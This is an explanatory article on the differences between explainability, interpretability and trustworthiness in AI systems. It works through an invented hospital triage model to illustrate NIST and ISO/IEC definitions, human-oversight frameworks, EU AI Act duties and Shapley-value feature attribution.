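# Explainability, interpretability and trustworthiness in AI systems, and what each gives human oversight

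## What explainability, interpretability and trustworthiness mean

Explainability, interpretability and trustworthiness are three properties of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They matter most where a system helps decide something about a person, such as a loan, a diagnosis or a prison sentence. Explainability is how well someone can describe the system's decision process in terms its audience understands. Interpretability is how well a person can tell what an output means for the decision at hand and what the output depends on. Trustworthiness is the system's ability to meet people's justified expectations of it in a way that others can verify.

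Explainability, interpretability and trustworthiness are different properties, though people often conflate them and assume that a system that explains itself has earned trust. A system can explain a bad decision fully and accurately, while one with years of good test results may not explain its decisions at all. The difference matters for human oversight, the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. The person assigned this work, the overseer, has to decide whether to let an output stand, and may have to rely mostly on an explanation.

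### An invented triage model

Suppose a hospital uses a small model to decide which patients go to intensive care. The model is an invention, and so are all its numbers. It estimates a patient's risk of death by adding up points:

Risk of death in per cent = 10 + 8 (aged 75 or over) + 12 (low blood pressure) − 6 (asthma) + 10 (both 75 or over and with low blood pressure)

From 35 upwards the model recommends intensive care, and below that the ordinary ward. Of every 1,000 patients, half are 75 or over, a fifth have low blood pressure and a tenth have asthma, independently of one another. That gives eight groups:

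| 75 or over | Low blood pressure | Asthma | Patients per 1,000 | Risk (%) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 360 | 10 | ward |
| yes | no | no | 360 | 18 | ward |
| no | yes | no | 90 | 22 | ward |
| yes | yes | no | 90 | 40 | intensive care |
| no | no | yes | 40 | 4 | ward |
| yes | no | yes | 40 | 12 | ward |
| no | yes | yes | 10 | 16 | ward |
| yes | yes | yes | 10 | 34 | ward |

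One patient in the last row is over 75 and has low blood pressure and asthma. She scores 34, one point short, so she goes to the ordinary ward.

She probably should not. Asthma protects nobody in this hospital. In the records from which the model learned, doctors had given patients with asthma intensive care, and the treatment kept more of them alive. The model has no input for the treatment, so the benefit shows up as six points off for asthma, and those six points now keep the same kind of patient out of intensive care. (A real pneumonia model with the same flaw lies behind the example.)

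### How a decision came about, and what it means

Much of the vocabulary comes from the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on 26 January 2023. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) links explainability to the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability to the meaning of its output, given the purpose it was designed for. According to NIST, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, interpretability covers why it did and what the decision means to the user, and the related term transparency covers what happened.

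The "how" of the triage model is easy to follow, since anyone who can add can get from the patient's record to the number 34. It is harder to see what 34 means. It estimates the risk for patients like her under the care that such patients used to receive, which for those with asthma was intensive care. An overseer who reads it as the patient's risk on an ordinary ward has misread it. To discover the mistake, the overseer would have to know where the minus six came from, which the formula doesn't show.

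*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), another NIST publication, gives the fullest argument for distinguishing the two terms. In its example of a car's "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's internal program detected irregularities in the fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. Broniatowski draws on research in experimental psychology according to which people hold a detailed representation of what they are shown and, in parallel, a rough sense of its meaning, which he calls the gist. A beachgoer given a probability distribution for rainfall concludes that there is "essentially no chance of rain" and goes to the beach. A meteorologist who can also read the model's coefficients might notice that a cold front is coming and stay at home.

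If he is right, nobody can certify a model as interpretable without naming the person who will use it, because a specialist may understand a screen that confuses a night nurse. But his case rests on a review of how people understand numbers and texts, which cannot establish how overseers of AI systems behave. Testing the distinction on people requires its own measures. Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, describe the two properties as "often conflated" and set out to measure them separately with psychometric methods.

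"How" and "why" also overlap. NIST's remedy for poor interpretability is to describe why a system made a particular prediction, but an engineer would answer that by describing the mechanism, which is the "how". The overseer in the triage case needs some of both, so the working definition of interpretability includes "what it depends on".

NIST's definitions come from version 1.0 of its framework, which is being revised. According to a notice now at the top of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these three deletions affects the definitions of explainability or interpretability. A notice on the online copy of another chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), showed that the revision was still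 in progress in mid-August 2026, and there appears to have been no news of a release by early October. The framework's name is more likely to change than these definitions, because the Trump administration now refers to AI as "super intelligence", as the trade outlet MeriTalk reported in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and one of NIST's centres already has the term in its name.

### Where usage differs

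Usage varies outside NIST. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards together, note "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. Their technical specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), responds by making explainability the umbrella term. It defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Explainability methods therefore include those that let people work out the reasons for themselves, without being given an explanation. The term covers both NIST's "how" and NIST's "why".

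Many machine-learning researchers, by contrast, call a model interpretable when a person can read its structure. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) summarises a demanding version of this idea from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which calls a model simulatable if a person can grasp the whole of it. Lipton also recognises post-hoc interpretability, which covers accounts that may be useful without showing precisely how the model works, such as "this bird is a cardinal because it resembles the cardinals in the training set".

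Rudin, whose definitions Broniatowski quotes, uses "interpretable" and "explainable" for different types of model. She defines an interpretable model as one whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. An explainable model is a black box with a second model built afterwards to explain it. She advises against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless someone can prove that no interpretable model is as accurate. Other researchers hold that interpretable models are usually somewhat less accurate. Rudin disputes that this is generally so, and Phillips and colleagues report both positions without choosing between them.

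Atf and Lewis nearly reverse NIST's definitions. They treat interpretability as analyzing a system's underlying reasoning, and explainability as describing the factors that drove a decision.

These differences in usage matter in practice. The triage model is clearly interpretable in the machine-learning sense, since its whole structure fits on one line. In NIST's sense, it is highly explainable but poorly interpretable, because the number on the screen is easy to misread. A hospital whose contract said "the model shall be interpretable" could receive exactly this model and have no grounds for complaint. It would do better to specify instead what the overseer must be able to tell from the output.

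For models that people can read, the safer term is "intrinsically interpretable". A draft of TS 6254 that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 reserves the term for models that hold their criteria and decision process in an intelligible form, and adds that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify. The draft also distinguishes two kinds of black box, a closed box, from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, and an opaque box, which lacks intrinsic interpretability however much access anyone has. A large neural network whose developer has published every parameter is therefore open but still opaque. For opaque models, people mostly rely on post-hoc explanations, which come from analysing a model after its training.

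### Four principles, and how an explanation can be clear yet false

Phillips and colleagues grant that not every AI system needs to explain itself. For those that do, they propose four principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience understands them.
- Explanation accuracy: the reasons correctly reflect what produced the output, or how the system works.
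- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A system satisfies the principles of explanation and meaningfulness if it gives reasons that its audience can understand. Neither principle requires those reasons to be true, so Phillips and colleagues added a separate requirement, explanation accuracy, which many papers call faithfulness.

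Suppose the hospital's software printed this note for the example patient: ten points that everyone gets, eight for age, twelve for low blood pressure, minus six for asthma. Any nurse would understand the note, but it is wrong because it omits the ten extra points for being old and having low blood pressure together. The listed points add up to 24 and the patient scored 34, so a careful reader might notice the error. If the note gave its reasons in words, without the numbers, the reader would see no discrepancy.

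An explanation can correctly predict every decision a model makes and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Take the rule "intensive care for patients of 75 or over with low blood pressure and no asthma, the ward for everyone else". It gives the right recommendation in all eight rows of the table, a kind of agreement that ISO/IEC's draft calls behavioural accuracy. But the triage model contains no such rule. It adds points and compares the sum with 35, and an overseer who knew only the rule would not learn that the patient missed intensive care by a single point. Atf and Lewis warn more generally that an explanatory model may match the original's predictions without reflecting its computations. The danger is greatest with post-hoc explanations, because separate software often generates them, sometimes only by submitting inputs to the model and collecting its outputs. An intrinsically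 interpretable model avoids the problem as long as people look at the model itself rather than a summary of it.

Explanation accuracy is also distinct from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement was right. "She goes to the ward because asthma took six points off and left her one short" is an accurate explanation of a bad decision. It is about the most useful explanation an overseer could get because it shows the fault, whereas a reassuring but false one would help to hide it.

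Phillips and colleagues allow an explanation to leave out a good deal and still count as accurate. A neuroscientist describes a finding differently to a colleague and to her parents, and a public alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" omits the meteorology for good reason. They concede that full detail can make an explanation useless to some audiences, and that a brief one may fail to characterise the system. For oversight, a sensible test is whether the missing part would have changed what the overseer did. An overseer who isn't told about the extra ten points gets a wrong idea of how much age matters, and if the explanation omits asthma, she misses the one thing she was there to notice.

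The principle of knowledge limits covers cases where a system should decline to answer. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird species classifier. It should report that it finds no bird when shown an apple, and that the image is too poor to identify the species when shown a blurred bird. The triage model has no such check, so it would score a newborn just as it would a pensioner, and return 10.

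### Rationale and justification

The March 2025 ISO/IEC draft, which is marked as subject to change, also distinguishes a rationale from a justification, though in everyday speech both are called "reasons". A rationale is the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system based a decision. It identifies causes that affected the decision process. A justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it affected the process. An explanation is either of these, expressed in a way that humans can understand.

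For the example patient, the rationale is that she scored 34 points and the threshold is 35. A justification might be that her condition is stable and the ward has a free bed with continuous monitoring. That could be true, and a doctor might consider it a good reason to send her to the ward, but it played no part in the model's output because the model has no input for stability or beds.

Under the draft's definition, an explanation can be acceptable even if it has no connection with the system's actual process. NIST's principle of explanation accuracy would exclude it. Justifications and rationales are both useful to an overseer. A justification can help her decide whether this patient can go to the ward, but it doesn't help her predict what the model will do with the next patient or notice that the asthma term needs repair. She needs rationales for two of the objectives that ISO/IEC list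 for explainability, which are finding the causes of an incorrect decision and making sure that a decision was made for the right reasons.

The difference between a rationale and a justification also matters in law. Broniatowski quotes Regulation B, a US rule on consumer credit, which requires lenders who refuse an application to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In ISO/IEC's terms, the lender must give a rationale; a plausible story about why it might have refused would not be enough. He also quotes a recital of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision". Under the draft's definition of explanation, that phrase, taken on its own, could cover a justification. ISO/IEC's vocabulary does not govern how courts read the GDPR, but anyone who drafts a duty to explain should state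 whether they want a rationale or a justification.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, so people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy and fail to trust one that is.

Phillips and colleagues open their report with a story that shows how easily trust can diverge from trustworthiness. One author's father had cancer. His oncologist described the disease, went through the options and answered his questions, and the father trusted the treatment because he had received an explanation he could understand. They tell the story in favour of explanation, and it makes a fair point about good medicine, but it gives no evidence that the treatment was the right one. The explanation raised the father's trust without changing how trustworthy the treatment was, and an equally warm and clear oncologist would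 presumably have won his trust for a worse one.

NIST instead expects that managing the risks of AI systems will make them more trustworthy, which will "in turn" cultivate public trust. That order is desirable but not guaranteed. When people trust a system more than its trustworthiness warrants, they are likely to over-rely on it and accept outputs that they should have rejected. The ISO/IEC draft addresses this risk in an annex on concerns and limitations, which has parts on excessive persuasion, confirmation bias and over-interpretation. Atf and Lewis, however, cite work suggesting that explanations can help to prevent excessive trust. Explanations could either encourage or prevent excessive trust, and experiments are needed to show which effect prevails.

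NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it does what its intended use requires and continues to do so. It should be safe, and it should withstand attacks and unexpected events. The people responsible for it should be transparent about it and accountable for it. It should protect privacy, and it should treat people fairly, with harmful bias under control. Finally, people should be able to explain and interpret it, which NIST counts as a single characteristic. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the rest, and considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristics. The triage model is as explainable as any system could be, but this does not make up for its failure on validity, because its score for patients with asthma does not estimate the risk that the hospital needs to know.

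ISO/IEC's draft defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". Taken literally, this would let a system qualify by meeting foolish expectations, so the working definition requires justified ones. The draft's examples of characteristics include reliability, safety, security and transparency, but not explainability. Elsewhere, ISO/IEC treats explainability as a means, with the overarching goal of evaluating whether a system is trustworthy.

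For oversight, it seems better to treat explainability as a means of evaluating trustworthiness than as part of it. If it were part of being trustworthy, an opaque system would fall short by definition, however well it performed. NIST does not go quite that far, since it accepts that the characteristics of trustworthiness rarely all apply in every setting. An explanation is one kind of evidence among several, and its value depends on what it lets people find out. NIST notes that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, and to keep doing so as the system changes. An opaque triage model might subtract the same six points for asthma, but the overseer could not see this in the formula, and the hospital would have to find it by testing.

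## Setting out what the overseer must be able to do

Human oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. Before the hospital buys any explanation tool for its triage model, it has to decide who will do this work, what they need to notice and what they may do about it.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for these decisions, which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define oversight as a deliberate "human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. By "deliberate" they mean that an organisation has given someone the role and trained them for it. A nurse who happens to notice an odd score is not overseeing the system in this sense, even though she has helped the patient. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less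 likely and less severe, so a hospital can't show that its oversight works just by having a written procedure.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues, which can fail in three ways. Suppose the triage screen shows only the number 34. The doctor can't question the six points subtracted for asthma because the information isn't available. If the six points appear in small type on a second page, the information is available but the doctor may not detect it. A doctor who sees them might conclude that asthma patients are at lower risk, which is a failure of interpretation. Better explanations help mainly with the first and third failures. The second depends more on screen design and time.

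Intervention has two preconditions. First, the overseer must understand the situation correctly and have the authority, skill and willingness to act. Second, the action must be feasible and address the risk. A ward doctor may have the authority to overrule the model but find no free bed in intensive care. Overruling the model for one patient also leaves its asthma term in place for the next patient.

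### Who oversees what

The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work itself, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. In the hospital, these are the decision about who goes to intensive care, the triage model, the ward doctor and the admission rules. The oversight layer has its own task (catching wrong placements), staff and organisation, and sometimes its own technology, such as software that records every override. One person can hold several roles. For example, the ward doctor uses the model in the task layer and oversees it when deciding whether to accept its recommendation.

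Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer often needs dividing into at least three:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Here it falls to the ward doctor.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns over many cases and changes the model, the task or the organisation. A clinical safety officer, who is responsible for the safety of the hospital's software, could do this.
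- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, and an auditor can supply it.

The boundaries are not entirely clear. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but in their example a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order that a model be retrained, which would take weeks at least.

The division matters because some faults are hard to see in individual cases. Ten patients in every 1,000 are 75 or over and have both low blood pressure and asthma. A doctor who meets a few of them in a year could overrule the model each time and never suspect a pattern. Over 10,000 patients, the safety officer would find that the model recommended the ward for all 100 of these patients, but intensive care for all 900 patients of the same age group and blood pressure without asthma. The officer needs records of the model's inputs and recommendations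 to make that comparison, and it helps if doctors report their overrides.

The framework comes with a template for documenting all this, which Gaube and colleagues filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it usefully exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. But the template's designers ran these trials themselves, and they tested whether it helps people think through oversight, not whether it reduces harm.

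### How much oversight should achieve

Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. In error detection, they identify inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires them to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones unchanged, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

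The triage model makes even a handover difficult, since it will score a newborn without signalling a problem, and staff have to notice for themselves. Detecting errors also doesn't guarantee synergy. Suppose the model's only mistakes are the ten patients per 1,000 described above. A doctor who moves five of them to intensive care has detected errors. But if the same doctor also overrules eight correct recommendations, the hospital ends up with thirteen wrong placements instead of ten, and it would have done better to follow the model every time. A hospital should therefore say whether it is aiming for handover, error detection or synergy. Saying that the doctor can override the model isn't enough, because a doctor with that power might achieve all three or none.

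### Four conditions for an effective overseer

What must be true of the overseer for any of this to work? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, answer with four conditions, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this test.
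- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which risks there are and which action would reduce them.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can undermine this, as can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risks. Someone who oversees a university's admissions system and marks down applicants of colour has the other three conditions and is still not effective.

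The first three conditions, on their account, amount to moral responsibility. This has an uncomfortable consequence for organisations that put a person in the loop mainly to have someone to blame, because an overseer without the power or the knowledge to prevent a harm isn't morally responsible for it. (Legal responsibility is another matter, as Sterz and colleagues note.)

They also list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and match them to the four conditions. Of the four conditions, explanations, what-if analyses, logs, and clearer inputs and outputs contribute only to epistemic access. Training is the only factor they credit with helping all four. The matching is a considered judgement that in places still needs empirical research, but it puts a sensible limit on what to expect from explainability, since even a perfect explanation won't help a doctor who has only ten seconds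 to act or who expects trouble for overruling the machine.

The ward doctor's double role can also interfere with oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both correct unfairness and invite only the best candidates, and who may find that these duties conflict. A doctor who oversees the triage model while also being responsible for the last intensive-care bed is in much the same position. Good intentions are hard to produce by design, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and research on job design, suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes them more likely.

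The four conditions are deliberately vague. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough. Their approach still complements that of Gaube and colleagues. A hospital can check before launch whether its doctors have the authority, knowledge, time and motivation to oversee the model, but it needs a trial or actual use to learn whether harm has fallen.

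### Which tool answers which question

Epistemic access is easier to specify as a set of questions. Five questions cover most of what an overseer needs to know, and they call for different tools. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs and records how the output changes. A confidence score indicates how likely an output is to be right, and it is well calibrated if the system is right about as often as the score indicates. The table applies the questions to the triage model, using the example patient, who scored 34, as the ward doctor's case.

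| Question | Property and tool | Ward doctor | Clinical safety officer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does this score mean? | Interpretability: a plain label beside the score, instructions, training | It is the risk under the care such patients used to get, which for asthma was intensive care | Has treatment changed since the hospital collected the records? | Do the instructions state what the score refers to? |
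| What produced it? | Explainability: the formula itself, or feature attribution for an opaque model | 10 + 8 + 12 − 6 + 10 = 34 | The asthma term kept 100 of 10,000 patients out of intensive care | Does the explanation on the screen match the formula? |
| What would change it? | Explainability: sensitivity analysis | Without asthma she would score 40 and go to intensive care | Asthma changes the recommendation only for patients of 75 or over with low blood pressure | With low blood pressure and no asthma, age alone decides: 22 or 40. Is that medically justified? |
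| How sure is it? | Trustworthiness of the single output: a confidence score, checked for calibration | The model doesn't say; 34 is a risk of death | Do predicted risks match actual deaths, for asthma patients too? | Who tested this, and on which patients? |
| Should the system be in use at all? | Trustworthiness: validity tests, incident records, comparison with care without the model | Disregard the output for this patient and report it | Suspend the model for patients with asthma until someone repairs it | Does the evidence support the intended use, and can someone stop the model? |

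The fourth row is easy to get wrong because a percentage on a screen looks like a statement of confidence. A doctor could easily read 34 as "the model is only 34 per cent sure". Explanations help least with the last row, since a model can produce good explanations and still be unfit for use.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes the triage of emergency patients. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems expressly cite systems that prioritise patients in an emergency department. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A hospital that applied the triage model to emergency arrivals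 would probably be using a high-risk system.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider (usually the developer) must make the system transparent enough for the deployer (here the hospital) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. "When appropriate", they must also cover performance for specific groups and describe the training data. These two items would matter most for the triage model, since they could reveal the asthma problem. The instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't plainly require every high-risk system to provide this.

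Article 14 concerns the overseers. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the provider must supply the system in such a way that they can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
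- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues, who analysed a near-final version of the Act, find most of their conditions in this list. Understanding and interpretation belong to epistemic access, and the last two abilities belong to causal power and self-control. Their condition of fitting intentions has little direct equivalent in the list. They also point out that the list omits the system's inputs, an omission that matters in a hospital. If someone had recorded the example patient's blood pressure as normal, she would have scored 12 instead of 34, and a doctor who could interpret a 12 perfectly would still have been misled.

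Article 26(2) requires deployers to give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Legislators have softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that organisations must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

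That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26. For systems under Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI in products regulated under Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 111, under which a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital could therefore go on using an old triage model indefinitely without meeting Article 14. If repairing the asthma term counted as a significant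 change, it would bring the model under the new duties, which could discourage the repair.

### What patients and customers can ask for

Like the overseer, a person affected by a decision may need an explanation. Article 86 gives them a right to one if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (except critical infrastructure systems) and has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

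The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so on its face the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. It is therefore unclear how far anyone can rely on the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and the Court of Justice has read a strong right to an explanation into the General Data Protection Regulation. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough,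 but a complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step would not. If the company claimed trade secrets, it had to submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

"Actually applied" points to a rationale, in ISO/IEC's sense, rather than a justification. Article 86 is less clear about which it requires. A hospital could describe the model's role and give its own medical reasons as the "main elements" of the decision without mentioning the six points for asthma. The example patient would learn far more from the sort of answer the Court had in mind, such as "Without asthma on your record, you would have gone to intensive care", and she could contest it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for the same standard under the AI Act, saying that explanations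 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

The data protection right is narrower in one respect, because it applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. If the ward doctor really decides, the patient may have to rely on Article 86, which covers decisions people make based on an AI output. According to an article from the research programme AlgoSoc, however, the newer right is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because the older one overshadows it.

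### What remains undefined

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it does not define what level of performance is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is also hard to set a clear standard for the components of effective oversight, such as understanding a system's limitations sufficiently or recognising automation bias. The article is specific mainly about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for fields such as policing and border control.

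Another weakness of the duty on automation bias is that it relies on awareness. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but a tired doctor who knows about it can still accept a wrong recommendation. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the focus on providers for neglecting design and context as causes. The hospital, for instance, controls staffing and time pressure.

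The Act's vocabulary is also loose. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) complain that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. They quote the 2021 proposal, but the adopted Article 13 has much the same problem. It refers to information to "explain" an output and information to "interpret" it, without saying how the two differ.

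Technical standards are meant to fill some of these gaps. A provider that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply, although Sterz and colleagues point out that courts will still have to decide whether a given arrangement is effective. The standards are late, and the legislators cite that delay among the reasons for the Omnibus. The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). A companion draft, prEN 18229-2, covers transparency.

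The draft's table of contents at DIN shows a more practical approach than the Act's. It distinguishes retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on how quickly people must react, on overload, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving to a safe state each have their own clause. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which suggests that the final standard may require more than awareness of it. All of this could still change.

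A hospital that buys a triage model in the meantime has to write its own requirements, and it can make them concrete enough to test:

- From the screen alone, a ward doctor can say which kind of care the risk score assumes.
- The doctor can see the recorded inputs and correct them.
- The doctor can override a recommendation in time to affect where the patient goes. If the hospital wants a written reason, it collects it afterwards, because some people will let a bad output stand to avoid the report.
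- The clinical safety officer receives regular counts of recommendations, overrides and deaths for each group of patients.
- A named person can suspend the model at any hour, and the ward has practised working without it.

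## Showing which inputs counted with feature attribution

A doctor who sees a score of 34 will usually want to know which facts about the patient led to it. With the triage model she can look at the formula, but with an opaque model she would have to rely on feature attribution. This method gives each input a share of the output, which can be positive or negative and is usually measured against a reference case called the baseline.

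Even in the triage model, it isn't obvious how to divide the ten extra points for the combination between age and blood pressure. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they divide such shared points and in what they use as a baseline.

### How Shapley values divide a score

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular attribution method based on Shapley values. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as their earnings.

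Compare the example patient with a patient who is under 75 and has normal blood pressure and no asthma. That patient scores 10, so there are 24 points to divide. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the baseline patient.
2. Change the three inputs one at a time to the example patient's values, and note how far each change moves the score.
3. Repeat this for every order in which the inputs could change. With three inputs there are six.
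4. Average the changes for each input.

| Order of changes | Age | Blood pressure | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| age, blood pressure, asthma | +8 | +22 | −6 |
| age, asthma, blood pressure | +8 | +22 | −6 |
| asthma, age, blood pressure | +8 | +22 | −6 |
| blood pressure, age, asthma | +18 | +12 | −6 |
| blood pressure, asthma, age | +18 | +12 | −6 |
| asthma, blood pressure, age | +18 | +12 | −6 |
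| **Average** | **+13** | **+17** | **−6** |

The extra ten points go to whichever of age and blood pressure changes later. Each changes later in half of the orders, so each gets five points on average.

For the general formula, let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in a set S have the patient's values and all the others have the baseline's. With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

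where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is what input i adds once the inputs in S have changed. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those inputs come before it. For age, the formula gives ⅓ × 8 + ⅙ × 8 + ⅙ × 18 + ⅓ × 18 = 13, as in the table.

The number of sets doubles with each additional input, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them.

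Why average over orders at all? The justification is a theorem. Shapley values are the only division that has all of these properties:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Here, 13 + 17 − 6 = 24.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount in every combination get the same share.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the output gets a share of zero.
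- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Lundberg and Lee prove a version of the theorem that uses a property they call consistency, which means that if a developer alters a model so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, that input's share must not fall. An overseer would want this property because without it, a developer could raise the points for low blood pressure and the explanation could show blood pressure mattering less.

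### The choice of baseline

SHAP normally compares a patient with the average over many patients rather than with one chosen patient. In the triage hospital, the average score is 10 + 4 + 2.4 − 0.6 + 1 = 16.8, because half the patients are 75 or over, a fifth have low blood pressure, a tenth have asthma and a tenth get the extra ten points. Each input stays at its average over all patients until it is changed to the patient's own value.

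Changing age raises the average score by 5 points (from 16.8 to 21.8) if it changes before blood pressure, and by 9 points (from 30.4 to 39.4) if it changes after, so age's share is the mean of the two, 7. Blood pressure adds 13.6 or 17.6 points depending on the order, so its share is 15.6. Asthma's share is −5.4 in every order, because the average already includes a reduction of 0.6 for the patients who have it. The three shares sum to 17.2, which is 34 − 16.8.

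Other baselines are possible too:

| Baseline | Its score | Age | Blood pressure | Asthma | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with none of the three features | 10 | +13 | +17 | −6 | +24 |
| The average over all patients | 16.8 | +7 | +15.6 | −5.4 | +17.2 |
| A patient of 75 or over with normal blood pressure and no asthma | 18 | 0 | +22 | −6 | +16 |
| The same patient without asthma | 40 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

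The patient and the model are the same in every row, but the points attributed to age range from 0 to 13. None of the rows is wrong, because each explains the difference between her score of 34 and a particular baseline. An attribution is therefore incomplete unless its baseline is stated. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They recommend reporting the choices behind an attribution along with the result, and they provide a ten-item checklist for doing so.

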